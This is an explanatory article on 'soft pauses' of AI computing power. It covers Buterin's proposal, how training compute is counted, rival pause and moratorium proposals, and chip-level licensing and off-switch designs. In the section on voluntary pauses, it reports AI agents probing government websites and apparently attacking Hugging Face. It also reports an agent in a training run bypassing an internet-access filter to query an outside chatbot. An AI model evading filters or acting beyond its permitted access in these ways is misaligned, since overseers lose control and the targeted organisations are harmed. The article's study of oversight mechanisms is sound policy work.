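# Soft pauses on AI hardware: enforcement through chips and the liability rules that would go with them

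## Why regulators look to AI chips

A soft pause is a temporary, reversible cut in the computing power available for industrial-scale AI, which governments would prepare in advance and use only if danger rose. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it in January 2025 as a stronger step to take if liability rules proved too weak. Liability rules make people pay for harm after they cause it, while a soft pause is a form of regulation that would restrict what they can do beforehand, through controls on chips.

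*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that a government trying to slow AI would find computing power, or compute, much easier to control than data, algorithms or the people who write them. Anyone can easily copy a dataset or a published method, but a chip is a physical object that sits in a building, draws electricity and cannot do one customer's work while it is doing another's.

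### Training, inference and the chips that do both

Current AI models are neural networks. Each consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and instructions for combining them with the user's input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. For a language model, the computer runs a passage of text through the network, compares the predicted next word with the real one, works out how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the computation that runs the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer a request or carry out a task.

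One training run takes vastly more compute than one answer, but a popular model gives a great many answers. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates from around 2021 in which inference, the running of trained models, took 60% of the energy Google spent on machine learning and made up about 90% of the AI workload at Amazon's cloud business. Those shares predate ChatGPT and can't be used to estimate today's split, but they suggest that switching off every AI chip to stop training would also stop a large amount of inference.

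Training and inference also overlap. When a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, generating the data is technically inference. But in its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) counts that computation towards the second model's training unless the data is public, and includes the computation used for samples the developer discarded.

An AI chip is a processor built to train or run neural networks in data centres. Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying large grids of numbers, which splits into thousands of small calculations that a suitable chip can do at the same time. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first designed for drawing images on screens, suit this work well, and researchers adopted them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. Nvidia is the dominant seller. Its newest generation, Rubin, already runs at Google Cloud,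 Microsoft Azure and Oracle Cloud, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). Google also designs a competing chip, the tensor processing unit (TPU), and rents it to customers to train or run models.

Training a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability, would take too long on any single chip, so operators join chips into clusters. NVIDIA fits 72 Rubin GPUs into one rack, where each chip has about 3 terabytes a second of bandwidth to its neighbours but only 0.45 terabytes a second to the network outside the rack. Asianet Newsable's *Super Micro Starts Shipping Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 Racks* describes a system from the server maker Supermicro that links 16 of these racks, for a total of 1,152 GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) advertises network switches for sites with a million GPUs.

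These links matter a great deal for training. Each chip works on part of the problem and has to exchange results with the others repeatedly, so slow links leave expensive chips idle. Running one copy of a finished model takes fewer chips, perhaps a few dozen according to Sastry and colleagues.

### How to count a training run

Regulators measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. To find the total for a run, the European Commission multiplies four quantities:

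C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is the utilisation, the fraction of that peak speed the chips achieve. It is below 1 because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another.

Take 100,000 Rubin GPUs running for five months, or 150 days, which is 12.96 million seconds. NVIDIA rates each chip at 17.5 petaFLOPS for training with 8-bit numbers, and one petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ operations a second. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation in its own examples. That may flatter a cluster of this size, but it will do here:

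100,000 × 12,960,000 × (17.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP, which the cluster in the example would do in a little over three hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises this threshold for staying fixed while training runs grow. A cluster of this size is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* gives a very rough estimate of 183,500 to 286,100 Rubin GPUs shipped in one quarter, so 100,000 of them would be about a third to just over half of that quarter's supply.

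The result depends heavily on which peak speed goes into the formula. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and manufacturers publish a separate speed for each format. The table repeats the calculation with the same number of chips, 150 days and 50% utilisation. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that many older estimates use as a unit, and Blackwell Ultra is the generation before Rubin.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed per chip (petaFLOPS) | Total for the run (FLOP) |
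|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit | 0.989 | 6.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Blackwell Ultra | 8-bit | 5 | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | 16-bit | 4 | 2.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Rubin | 8-bit | 17.5 | 1.1 × 10²⁸ |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35 | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |

The European Commission tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, although a 4-bit multiplication does less for the model than a 16-bit one. Under that rule, the total for the same Rubin cluster running for the same five months can vary almost ninefold depending on the number format. Data sheets can also lead to errors. NVIDIA lists a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs at 720 petaFLOPS for 8-bit work, or 10 per chip. Wccftech gives 10 as the "sparse" speed, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros, and 5 as the "dense" speed that applies to ordinary training. Using the sparse figure by mistake would double the estimate, while the Commission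 asks for estimates accurate to within 30%.

A developer can also estimate the total FLOP from the size of the model and its training data. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. The Commission gives the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Because one method relies on hardware records and the other on model records, an inspector could question a large gap between their results.

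### Detectable, excludable, quantifiable

Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart from the other ingredients of AI: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and it has a very concentrated supply chain. Later writers mostly repeat this list. A pause would depend on all four properties, since somebody has to find the chips, withhold them and check how much was withheld, and that is easier when few companies make them.

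Large computing clusters are detectable because of their physical size. NVIDIA puts 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, so the cluster in the worked example would need about 250 megawatts and cooling equipment to match. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. Satellite images cannot show whether a site is running a training run or a climate simulation, and Sastry and colleagues concede that an outsider would need the data centre's owner to report what the machines are doing.

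AI chips are excludable because whoever holds one can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Information can't be physically cut off in this way. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips give the government something physical to control, and since October 2022 it has barred sales of the most capable AI chips to China, while exempting consumer devices such as gaming chips. Sastry and colleagues report serious doubts about how well it enforces these rules, and warn that consumer chips keep getting more powerful, which could blur the line between restricted and exempt chips.

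Compute is also quantifiable. Chips come in whole numbers with published specifications, whereas nobody has a good unit for the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues call compute easy to measure, report and verify. That seems right for hardware but looks optimistic for training runs. The number formats are one reason. Another is that, as Ansari points out, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on figures that companies supply themselves, and none of them has built an independent technical means of checking them.

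Even a perfect count would measure only an input to AI systems, and regulators would still have to infer the danger. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, but Sastry and colleagues accept that it is a coarse proxy, and that some specialised models could do serious harm with very little of it. Controls on compute suit frontier systems that need enormous clusters, but would do little about a small model built for a narrow military use, for example.

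### A supply chain with few suppliers

AI chips are much easier to find, withhold and count because very few companies can make them. The steps that the fewest companies can perform come early in production.

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC buys these machines to fabricate chips that other companies design. It produces about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. AI processors also need fast memory right beside them. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the kind they use, high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips. Each Rubin GPU carries eight stacks, according to Tom's Hardware. TSMC also dominates the final step, joining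 processor and memory into a single package, with a process called CoWoS. Koopmanschap and Barten see no alternative to it at comparable scale or yield.

Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries assemble its Rubin systems. Inspectors would have to watch all of them to track finished racks, but only a handful of sites if they started at the fabrication and packaging plants. Most proposals for a chip registry, a record of who holds each chip, therefore begin at those plants. Competition among chip designers does little to reduce this concentration, because a cloud company that replaces Nvidia's GPUs with its own chip still needs advanced fabrication, and TSMC does nearly all of that.

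This leverage has two limits. Control over factories affects only new chips, not the millions already in data centres. The supply chain may also become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that a Chinese firm had made a fairly advanced chip for Huawei's phones despite the export controls, and Ansari argues that the period in which a few suppliers could build controls into the world's AI hardware is already getting shorter. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, expect the supply chain to stay concentrated in the coming years and consider a secret factory for frontier chips infeasible for now.

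### Signatures, firmware and attestation

Enforcing a pause through the chips requires a way to tell genuine orders from forged ones. Digital signatures already do this, for example when a phone installs an update.

To sign messages, a person first generates two matching numbers, called keys. She keeps the private key secret and gives everyone the public key. Her computer combines each message with the private key to produce a third number, the signature, which is sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can run a calculation on the message and signature. If the result is correct, the signer held the private key and nobody has altered the message since. The public key can be used only to check signatures, and an ordinary computer would take an impractically long time to work out the private key from it. RSA, the algorithm that Washington failed to contain, is one common way of making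 signatures.

A valid signature does not prove that a message is true, sensible or recent, or that the private key was not stolen. Still, a chip can check a signature easily. Ansari describes a proposed design in which small circuits on the chip hold a public key in permanent memory and use it to verify usage licences, which are signed messages that allow the chip to do a set amount of work.

Firmware is the software, stored in a device, that starts the hardware and controls it at a level below the operating system. A manufacturer can change how a chip behaves by updating its firmware, without changing the silicon. An attacker who obtains the manufacturer's signing key can do the same.

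In attestation, the chip itself holds a private key and uses it to sign a report about its state, such as which firmware it is running. An outsider checks the report with the matching public key. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that the most recent AI chips have a related feature, confidential computing, which shields data while the chip works on it and already allows some kinds of verification. The Board doubts that this feature would withstand every method available to a state. An outsider can trust a chip's report only as long as the chip's owner has not extracted the private key. The owner has physical access to the chip and can spend as much time and money as it has on trying to extract the key.

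## What a soft pause is and what it is not

Buterin would use signatures like these to enforce a soft pause. AI chips would stop unless international bodies kept signing permission for them to run. He set out the idea on 5 January 2025 in the essay *d/acc: one year later* (Buterin, 2025). The term d/acc refers to speeding up technology that helps people defend themselves, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software, without giving more power to a central authority.

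The most persuasive objection Buterin received to an earlier version of this programme came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental work) might be only three years away, and superintelligence, which would far surpass people, another three. Defences would not mature in that time, they said, unless somebody also slowed the dangerous work. So Buterin asked what regulation he would support if the risk were very high and perhaps only five years remained.

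### A button for industrial hardware

He was wary of most regulation. California's bill SB-1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, and he thought such thresholds went out of date too fast. DeepSeek had just trained its V3 model for $6 million, and developers of newer models were shifting their spending from training to inference. He also thought armed forces were the most likely to cause a catastrophe, and expected governments to exempt them from any safety law. He therefore preferred liability, with the soft pause as a fallback.

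Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a "global soft pause button"* quotes Buterin as wanting the "capability to reduce worldwide available compute" by about 90–99% for one to two years "at a critical period". His example of a warning sign that would justify a pause is a nearly superintelligent AI that begins to act in ways that could lead to disaster.

If a 90% cut in compute fell evenly on every owner, a developer with 100,000 Rubin GPUs would be left with 10,000, and a 150-day training run would take about four years. After a 99% cut, the developer would have 1,000 GPUs and the run would take about 41 years. But Buterin prefers an all-or-nothing mechanism, in which nobody can authorise one industrial chip without authorising all the others, so the people in charge could not reserve a share of those chips for hospitals or safety researchers. The remaining 1–10% of compute would then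 presumably be consumer devices, plus any industrial hardware that escaped the scheme. On that reading, the 90–99% figure is a rough guess at how much of the world's compute sits in industrial chips.

He gives several reasons for stopping short of 100%. Governments would not need to put spy chips or kill switches in people's laptops, or force small countries to take harsh measures. He also expects consumers to resist any extension of the scheme to their own devices, because going online every week for a signature would be a nuisance. Before an emergency, he argues, having the button in place would barely burden developers.

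Buterin would target hardware because compute has strongly affected the quality of AI through several generations, especially in the early versions of a new method. He argues that with 10 to 100 times less compute, a runaway AI might lose a fast-moving struggle against humans that it would otherwise win. This is in some tension with his complaint about SB-1047, because a developer who can train a strong model for $6 million also needs less industrial hardware. He accepts that the button is a stopgap, because a laptop can probably do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today.

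Coinlive reports that when a commenter called the proposal naive without military enforcement, Buterin agreed that the task was daunting and replied that almost every proposal for dealing with powerful AI is difficult to some extent.

### Five questions to ask of any pause

People use "pause" for measures that have little in common. One can compare them by asking what each measure restricts, by how much, for how long, how it ends, and whether the people in charge can single out one company or country.

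A soft pause temporarily cuts most of the working compute of industrial AI hardware. It ends when permission to run returns and the same chips resume their work. Buterin's version would cut compute by 90–99% for one to two years, but an 80% cut for six months would also be a soft pause.

A system that let officials switch off one company's chips would also count as a soft pause, but it would lose the equal treatment that Buterin cares about a great deal. He fears that a pause relying on legal orders would gradually acquire exemptions for armies and other favoured users. He similarly objects to export controls, which he describes as a philosophy of trusting one's own side and not the other. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should gain a decisive lead and then press China into an agreement to limit its hardware. Buterin would rather restrict everyone equally and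 try to organise this cooperatively.

The best-known earlier proposal is an open letter that the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. More than 1,000 researchers and executives signed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. They asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The signatories wanted a verifiable pause, but "more powerful than GPT-4" does not specify a quantity that an inspector could measure.

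*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would cap training compute by banning training runs above a fixed threshold. It would set a separate limit for post-training, the further training a model receives after its main run. Developers whose runs exceeded a lower, monitored threshold could use only techniques on an approved list. If monitoring found worrying behaviour, the treaty's oversight body could also halt a single run or a whole class of runs. Some 2025 models would exceed the suggested limit.

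Under a cap of this kind, people could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* (2026) sketches such a regime and allows this on the ground that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. If somebody created a catastrophically dangerous system, regulators would have to monitor inference too, even on small clusters. A training cap by itself does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, while a soft pause would remove most of the chips it could run on.

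In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a measure with a confusingly similar name, the Compute Pause Button. One of them, Joep Meindertsma, belongs to the campaign group PauseAI. The button would temporarily halt training above a compute threshold and leave smaller runs alone. They rejected tests of dangerous capabilities as the trigger because these cannot reveal a danger that nobody has thought to test for. Compute is a cruder measure, but regulators can apply it before a model is trained.

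They concede that better methods will make any fixed threshold obsolete, so an expert panel would revise it regularly. The panel could lower the threshold when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. They mention 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster as figures regulators often discuss. The cluster figure equals roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed but only about 5,700 Rubin GPUs at 8-bit speed, so the panel would also have to decide which number format counts.

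Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to stop the construction of AI data centres. Another proposal would halt training-capable chips for ten years and leave AI services to inference-only chips, which run models efficiently but are impractical for training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation.

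| Measure | What it restricts | By how much | For how long | How it ends | Can it single anyone out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's soft pause | All work on industrial AI chips | 90–99% of world compute | 1–2 years | Signatures resume | No |
| 2023 open letter | Training of systems stronger than GPT-4 | All such training | At least 6 months | Labs restart training | No, it addresses all labs |
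| Training cap in FLOP | Training runs above a threshold | All runs above it | As long as the treaty lasts | Parties change the treaty | Yes, down to a single run |
| Compute Pause Button | Training runs above a threshold | All runs above it | Temporarily | Regulators lift the halt | Yes, if they license users one by one |
| Data-centre bill | Building and upgrading AI data centres in the US | All new capacity, no running capacity | Until Congress passes safeguards | A law expressly ends it | At home, no; abroad, it bars exports to countries without similar laws |
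| Ten-year halt | Chips capable of training | All such chips | 10 years | The term runs out | Depends on who takes part |
| Amodei's pacing | Speed of frontier development | By agreement | By agreement | By agreement | Depends on the agreement |

The soft pause is the only option in the table that would deliberately stop most inference as well as training, so it would be the most disruptive while it lasts. But unlike a cap on training runs, it could be enforced without knowing what a chip is computing.

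### Voluntary pauses and grid approvals

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the reinforcement learning of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In July, OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions) had probably attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks that summer, as it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

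OpenAI went further in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run bypassed a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The company then said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any inference in which they use tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI set no date for resuming and said it would wait until it was confident in additional safeguards.

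These pauses were temporary and reversible, and the September one even covered some inference. They still fall outside the definition because OpenAI restricted what it did with certain models without restricting the supply of compute. Its chips remained available for other work, its competitors' chips kept running, and nobody outside the company could order or prolong the pause. The August episode does provide some evidence for one assumption behind soft pauses, that a developer can stop frontier training at short notice and restart it.

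A halt to grid approvals for data centres, such as the one in Texas, is also not a soft pause, because it keeps new sites from drawing power but leaves the chips running at sites that are already connected. Cutting the supply to data centres already in operation would be much closer to a soft pause, although a grid operator can only cut off sites on its own grid.

### The moratorium on new data centres

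By December 2025, Sanders was calling for a halt to the construction of large AI data centres. Buterin replied to him on X on 17 December, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik responds to the controversy over the suspension of AI center construction* (2025). Basu's *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call* reports that Buterin argued policymakers and engineers should prepare a button that could cut compute by 90–99% if the risks became more acute, rather than slow AI down now. ChainCatcher adds that he wanted very large clusters treated differently from consumer hardware.

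Both accounts are second-hand. A third, *Vitalik Proposes Crypto Solutions to Cut AI Energy Use*, also says he warned that companies could evade limits on compute by splitting up data centres or moving them abroad. But it misreports the proposal, saying the cut would take place "within a year or two", so the warning may not be his.

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* on 25 March 2026. The US Senate text would ban building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. The ban would also cover sites above 20 megawatts that have either liquid cooling or at least 20 kilowatts of power for a single rack. By NVIDIA's figures, 20 megawatts would supply about 8,000 Rubin GPUs. The ban on upgrades would presumably stop owners from replacing old chips with faster ones, but they could keep using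 the chips they had, including for frontier training.

The moratorium would also be hard to end. Congress would first have to pass laws that provide for federal approval of AI products before release, share the gains from AI with workers, and keep new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate. Local communities would need the power to reject a site, and one of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly. Most of these conditions have little to do with whether frontier AI has become less dangerous. Once Congress had met them, companies would still need time to build data centres, whereas chips under a soft pause could restart once the signatures resumed.

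Still, the bill has a practical advantage over Buterin's button. It would take effect on the day it became law, and it needs no new kind of chip and no agreement with other countries. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Sanders's Senate office, presents the bill as a way to slow AI down so that democracy can catch up, and reports that more than 100 local communities already had moratoriums. New York has since passed one, according to WNYC's *Bernie Sanders Takes on Data Centers*, and fourteen other states have considered restrictions. The bill and the button are also compatible, because if fewer data centres existed when danger rose, governments would have fewer chips to stop.

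The Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026) reported in March that most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea of a moratorium. Democratic Senator John Fetterman agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that it would be a "surrender flag" to China, and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, predicted the loss of hundreds of thousands of well-paid jobs. The House version of the bill followed on 24 June, according to the US House of Representatives' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

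In the November elections the Democrats won a large House majority and control of the Senate. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a press conference on 17 November at which current and incoming House members urged Congress to pass the bill. President Trump, whose administration has promoted data centres, could still veto it. Jim McGovern, one of the bill's original cosponsors, attacked the White House for being "asleep at the switch" on AI, but his colleague Chellie Pingree spoke of energy prices, strain on the grid and pollution. Voters who oppose data centres on those grounds might have no interest in a button that stops AI chips once the power plants are running.

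### The case for preparing a pause

The argument for building a pause button in advance has five premises:

1. The danger from frontier AI may rise quickly.
2. Developers need industrial compute to build and run frontier AI.
3. Governments can cut that compute when the danger appears.
4. People can make good use of the time gained.
5. The people who hold this power will not abuse it.

If all five premises are true and preparation is cheap, governments have a good reason to prepare before they know whether they will need to act. The rest of this section covers only the fourth premise, that the time would be useful.

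Buterin values that time very highly, claiming that a year in "wartime mode" could easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work, though he gives no example to support the figure. Windows Central quotes him as saying just before this that the value of one or two years "should not be overstated", and the Chinese translation has the same meaning, but he almost certainly meant "understated".

He is more specific about what people should do with the time. He says an AI trying to take over the world would hack computers, create a plague and manipulate people, and he proposes defences against each. Some of these could advance while frontier training was paused. For example, he imagines a city in 2042 that contains an outbreak with air filters, cheap virus detectors and open-source vaccine recipes, none of which requires a more powerful model.

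Anthropic made a similar case in a June 2026 blog post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the Anthropic Institute. They worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors with little human help. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes them as wanting "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" so that "societal structures" and alignment research, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, could keep up. Like Buterin, they were asking for an option, and they would leave the decision to use it to governments and AI developers together.

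The company has obvious commercial interests, and its record on pausing is mixed. The Los Angeles Times notes that it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that earlier in 2026 it had weakened its own promise to halt dangerous work, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. But Clark and Favaro acknowledge the main difficulty. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," they write, and whoever carries on while others pause could end up in the lead. *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), from the Internet Governance Project (IGP), a policy research group, also disputes the underlying fear that self-improving software would lead to an autonomous, all-powerful AI. If IGP is right, the extra time from a pause has less value because there is less to prepare for.

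The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, takes a position in between. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but are less sure how much that would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They are not certain that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, partly because governments might regulate badly. They particularly worry about a political backlash that ends in broad bans on new data centres.

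Their figures show why even a short delay could matter. They put the doubling time of AI capabilities at seven months in software development and five in cybersecurity. If those trends continued, software development capabilities would grow about threefold in one year and 11-fold in two, by the same measures, and cybersecurity capabilities about fivefold and 28-fold. A pause that stopped this growth would let defenders prepare for a fixed level of capability. The figures don't show how much a cut in compute would slow the growth.

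Even so, Fist and colleagues would use the time differently. If AI research became dangerously automated, they would give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer, or to spreading the benefits of existing AI faster. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, which they think would allow more time to manage the risks. This is close to Aschenbrenner's strategy, which Buterin criticised.

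Fist and colleagues judge any intervention by five criteria, and a soft pause meets some of them better than others. It would not put cautious labs and countries at a disadvantage if it covered everyone, and if Buterin is right about the cost of preparation, it would cost little if the danger never came. But they also want an intervention to target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and to let existing AI keep spreading. Stopping every industrial chip would do neither. Their last criterion, that governments should not set up an apparatus open to misuse, is equivalent to the argument's fifth premise.

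The conflict over existing AI also weakens Buterin's case for the extra time. In the same essay, he says that AI will help build defences and that writing any kind of software is far easier than it was two years earlier. Most of the AI that helps with this work runs on industrial chips. If governments cut 90–99% of compute indiscriminately, the people securing software and designing vaccines would lose much of that help in the year when they were supposed to do a century's work.

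## Chips that need permission to run

Buterin's essay omits most of the engineering, including the circuits that would check the signatures. Hardware researchers had already designed something similar to help enforce export controls. Under their schemes, known as offline licensing, an AI chip runs only while it holds a valid usage licence, and a regulator stops the chip by not issuing new ones.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides every scheme of this kind into a licence, a meter and a throttling action. The licence sets how much work the chip may do, the meter counts that work, and the throttling action slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance.

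The meter could count hours, energy, multiplications or the data that moves between chips, and the choice determines who the scheme affects. A limit on traffic between chips would mostly affect work spread across many of them, including frontier training, while a limit on clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's operations, would treat all work alike. Modern GPUs already have counters for many of these quantities. But Ansari warns that manufacturers designed these counters for debugging, and considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

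Ordinary computers already contain parts of such a system. A feature called secure boot stops a computer from starting if its firmware lacks the right signature, which O'Gara and colleagues describe as an extreme throttling action. Intel sells licences, called Intel On Demand, that unlock extra functions in processors. These products show that a chip can check a signature and withhold a function, but their designers did not have to plan for an owner with a government's resources.

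### A licence file checked by firmware

The simplest detailed design comes from James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a system that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, without changing the silicon.

The licence is a small file with three entries: the number of clock cycles it allows, the identity number of the chip it is for, and a serial number of its own. The regulator signs the file with a private key. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that ran at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use that up in about a week:

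10¹⁵ ÷ (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

The chip then works through these steps:

1. When it starts, or when its allowance runs out, it looks in its memory for a licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, and that the allowance is a sensible figure (not negative, for example).
3. It checks the signature with the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
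4. If everything is in order, it permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to its meter.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step. If it finds no valid licence, it sends an error message and does no more computing until somebody supplies one.

The signature rules out counterfeits, the identity number stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. Owners could load several licences in advance to avoid interruptions, but in the basic version they would lose any unused allowance whenever the chip lost power.

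For this to work, the chip must reject firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. It must also reject older versions that lack the licensing check, and it needs some memory that the owner cannot rewrite. Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documentation that the H100 has all three features. He does not know how much protected memory is free, and thinks it may be only tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence used up one bit, 100 bits would cover weekly licences for less than two years. He suggests giving each licence a larger allowance, but a pause would then take longer to take effect. With monthly licences, some chips would run for almost a month after the regulator stopped signing them.

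Owners who had saved up licences could delay a pause for much longer. Petrie therefore suggests that regulators require attestation that an owner has used its earlier licences before issuing it more.

Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, although he had no access to the details of the chips. He expected the work to be easier than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some of its chips in 2021, because the firmware would not have to tell one kind of workload from another. The protection would be weak against owners who physically alter their chips, but he thinks such alterations might require expensive equipment and would be difficult to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

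### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

A single check in firmware is also a single point of failure. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) instead proposes building thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into the silicon of each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or routing data between parts of the chip. If a block runs out of allowance, it stops performing that operation and the chip's results become faulty.

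The blocks stop when permission fails to arrive, just as a train stops when its driver releases a lever that must be held down. Petrie chose this arrangement because it doesn't require sending an "off" signal, which can't reliably reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio and disconnected from the internet.

To get permission, a block generates a random number, called a nonce, and the owner sends it to the licensing authority. The authority signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into its circuitry, confirms that the licence matches the number, and adds to its allowance. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block performs.

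How much of the chip would this take up? A compact circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, and the other parts of the block are small, so Petrie budgets 40,000 for the whole. An H100 has 80 billion transistors. With 10,000 blocks, the sum is:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.005, or 0.5%

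This estimate treats a share of the transistors as a share of the chip's area and leaves out the shared circuitry that would carry licences to the blocks. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the blocks would still take up only a few per cent of the chip.

The number of signatures could be a bigger problem. In one calculation, Petrie assumes each block receives two licences a day. A cluster of 100,000 chips with 10,000 blocks each would then need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 every second. O'Gara and colleagues list checking licences across hundreds of thousands of chips as an open research question.

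In return, the design would make large-scale cheating much harder. An attacker would have to defeat thousands of separate circuits on every chip without damaging the chip itself, whereas attackers of computer systems usually need to succeed only once. The blocks hold only a public key, so there is no secret on the chip to steal. Petrie also suggests combining several kinds of block, including some that do not rely on cryptography, in case somebody finds a flaw in one of them.

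His main aim is to stop a secret, non-state project with about a billion dollars from using 10,000 or more chips without permission. He describes defending against a state that openly tries to unlock chips it already holds as a more ambitious goal. A soft pause might well need that level of protection, because a government that rejected the pause would already have the chips and no reason to hide what it was doing.

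### A separate processor in a sealed enclosure

Another approach puts the controls beside the AI chip. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, sketched a hardened security module for data-centre chips that would stop a chip from running unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, an operating licence. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024; HEG stands for "hardware-enabled guarantee") proposed certified firmware that could enforce whatever rules a group of countries agreed on.

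Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. They would seal each AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second, general-purpose processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could record, encrypt or block them.

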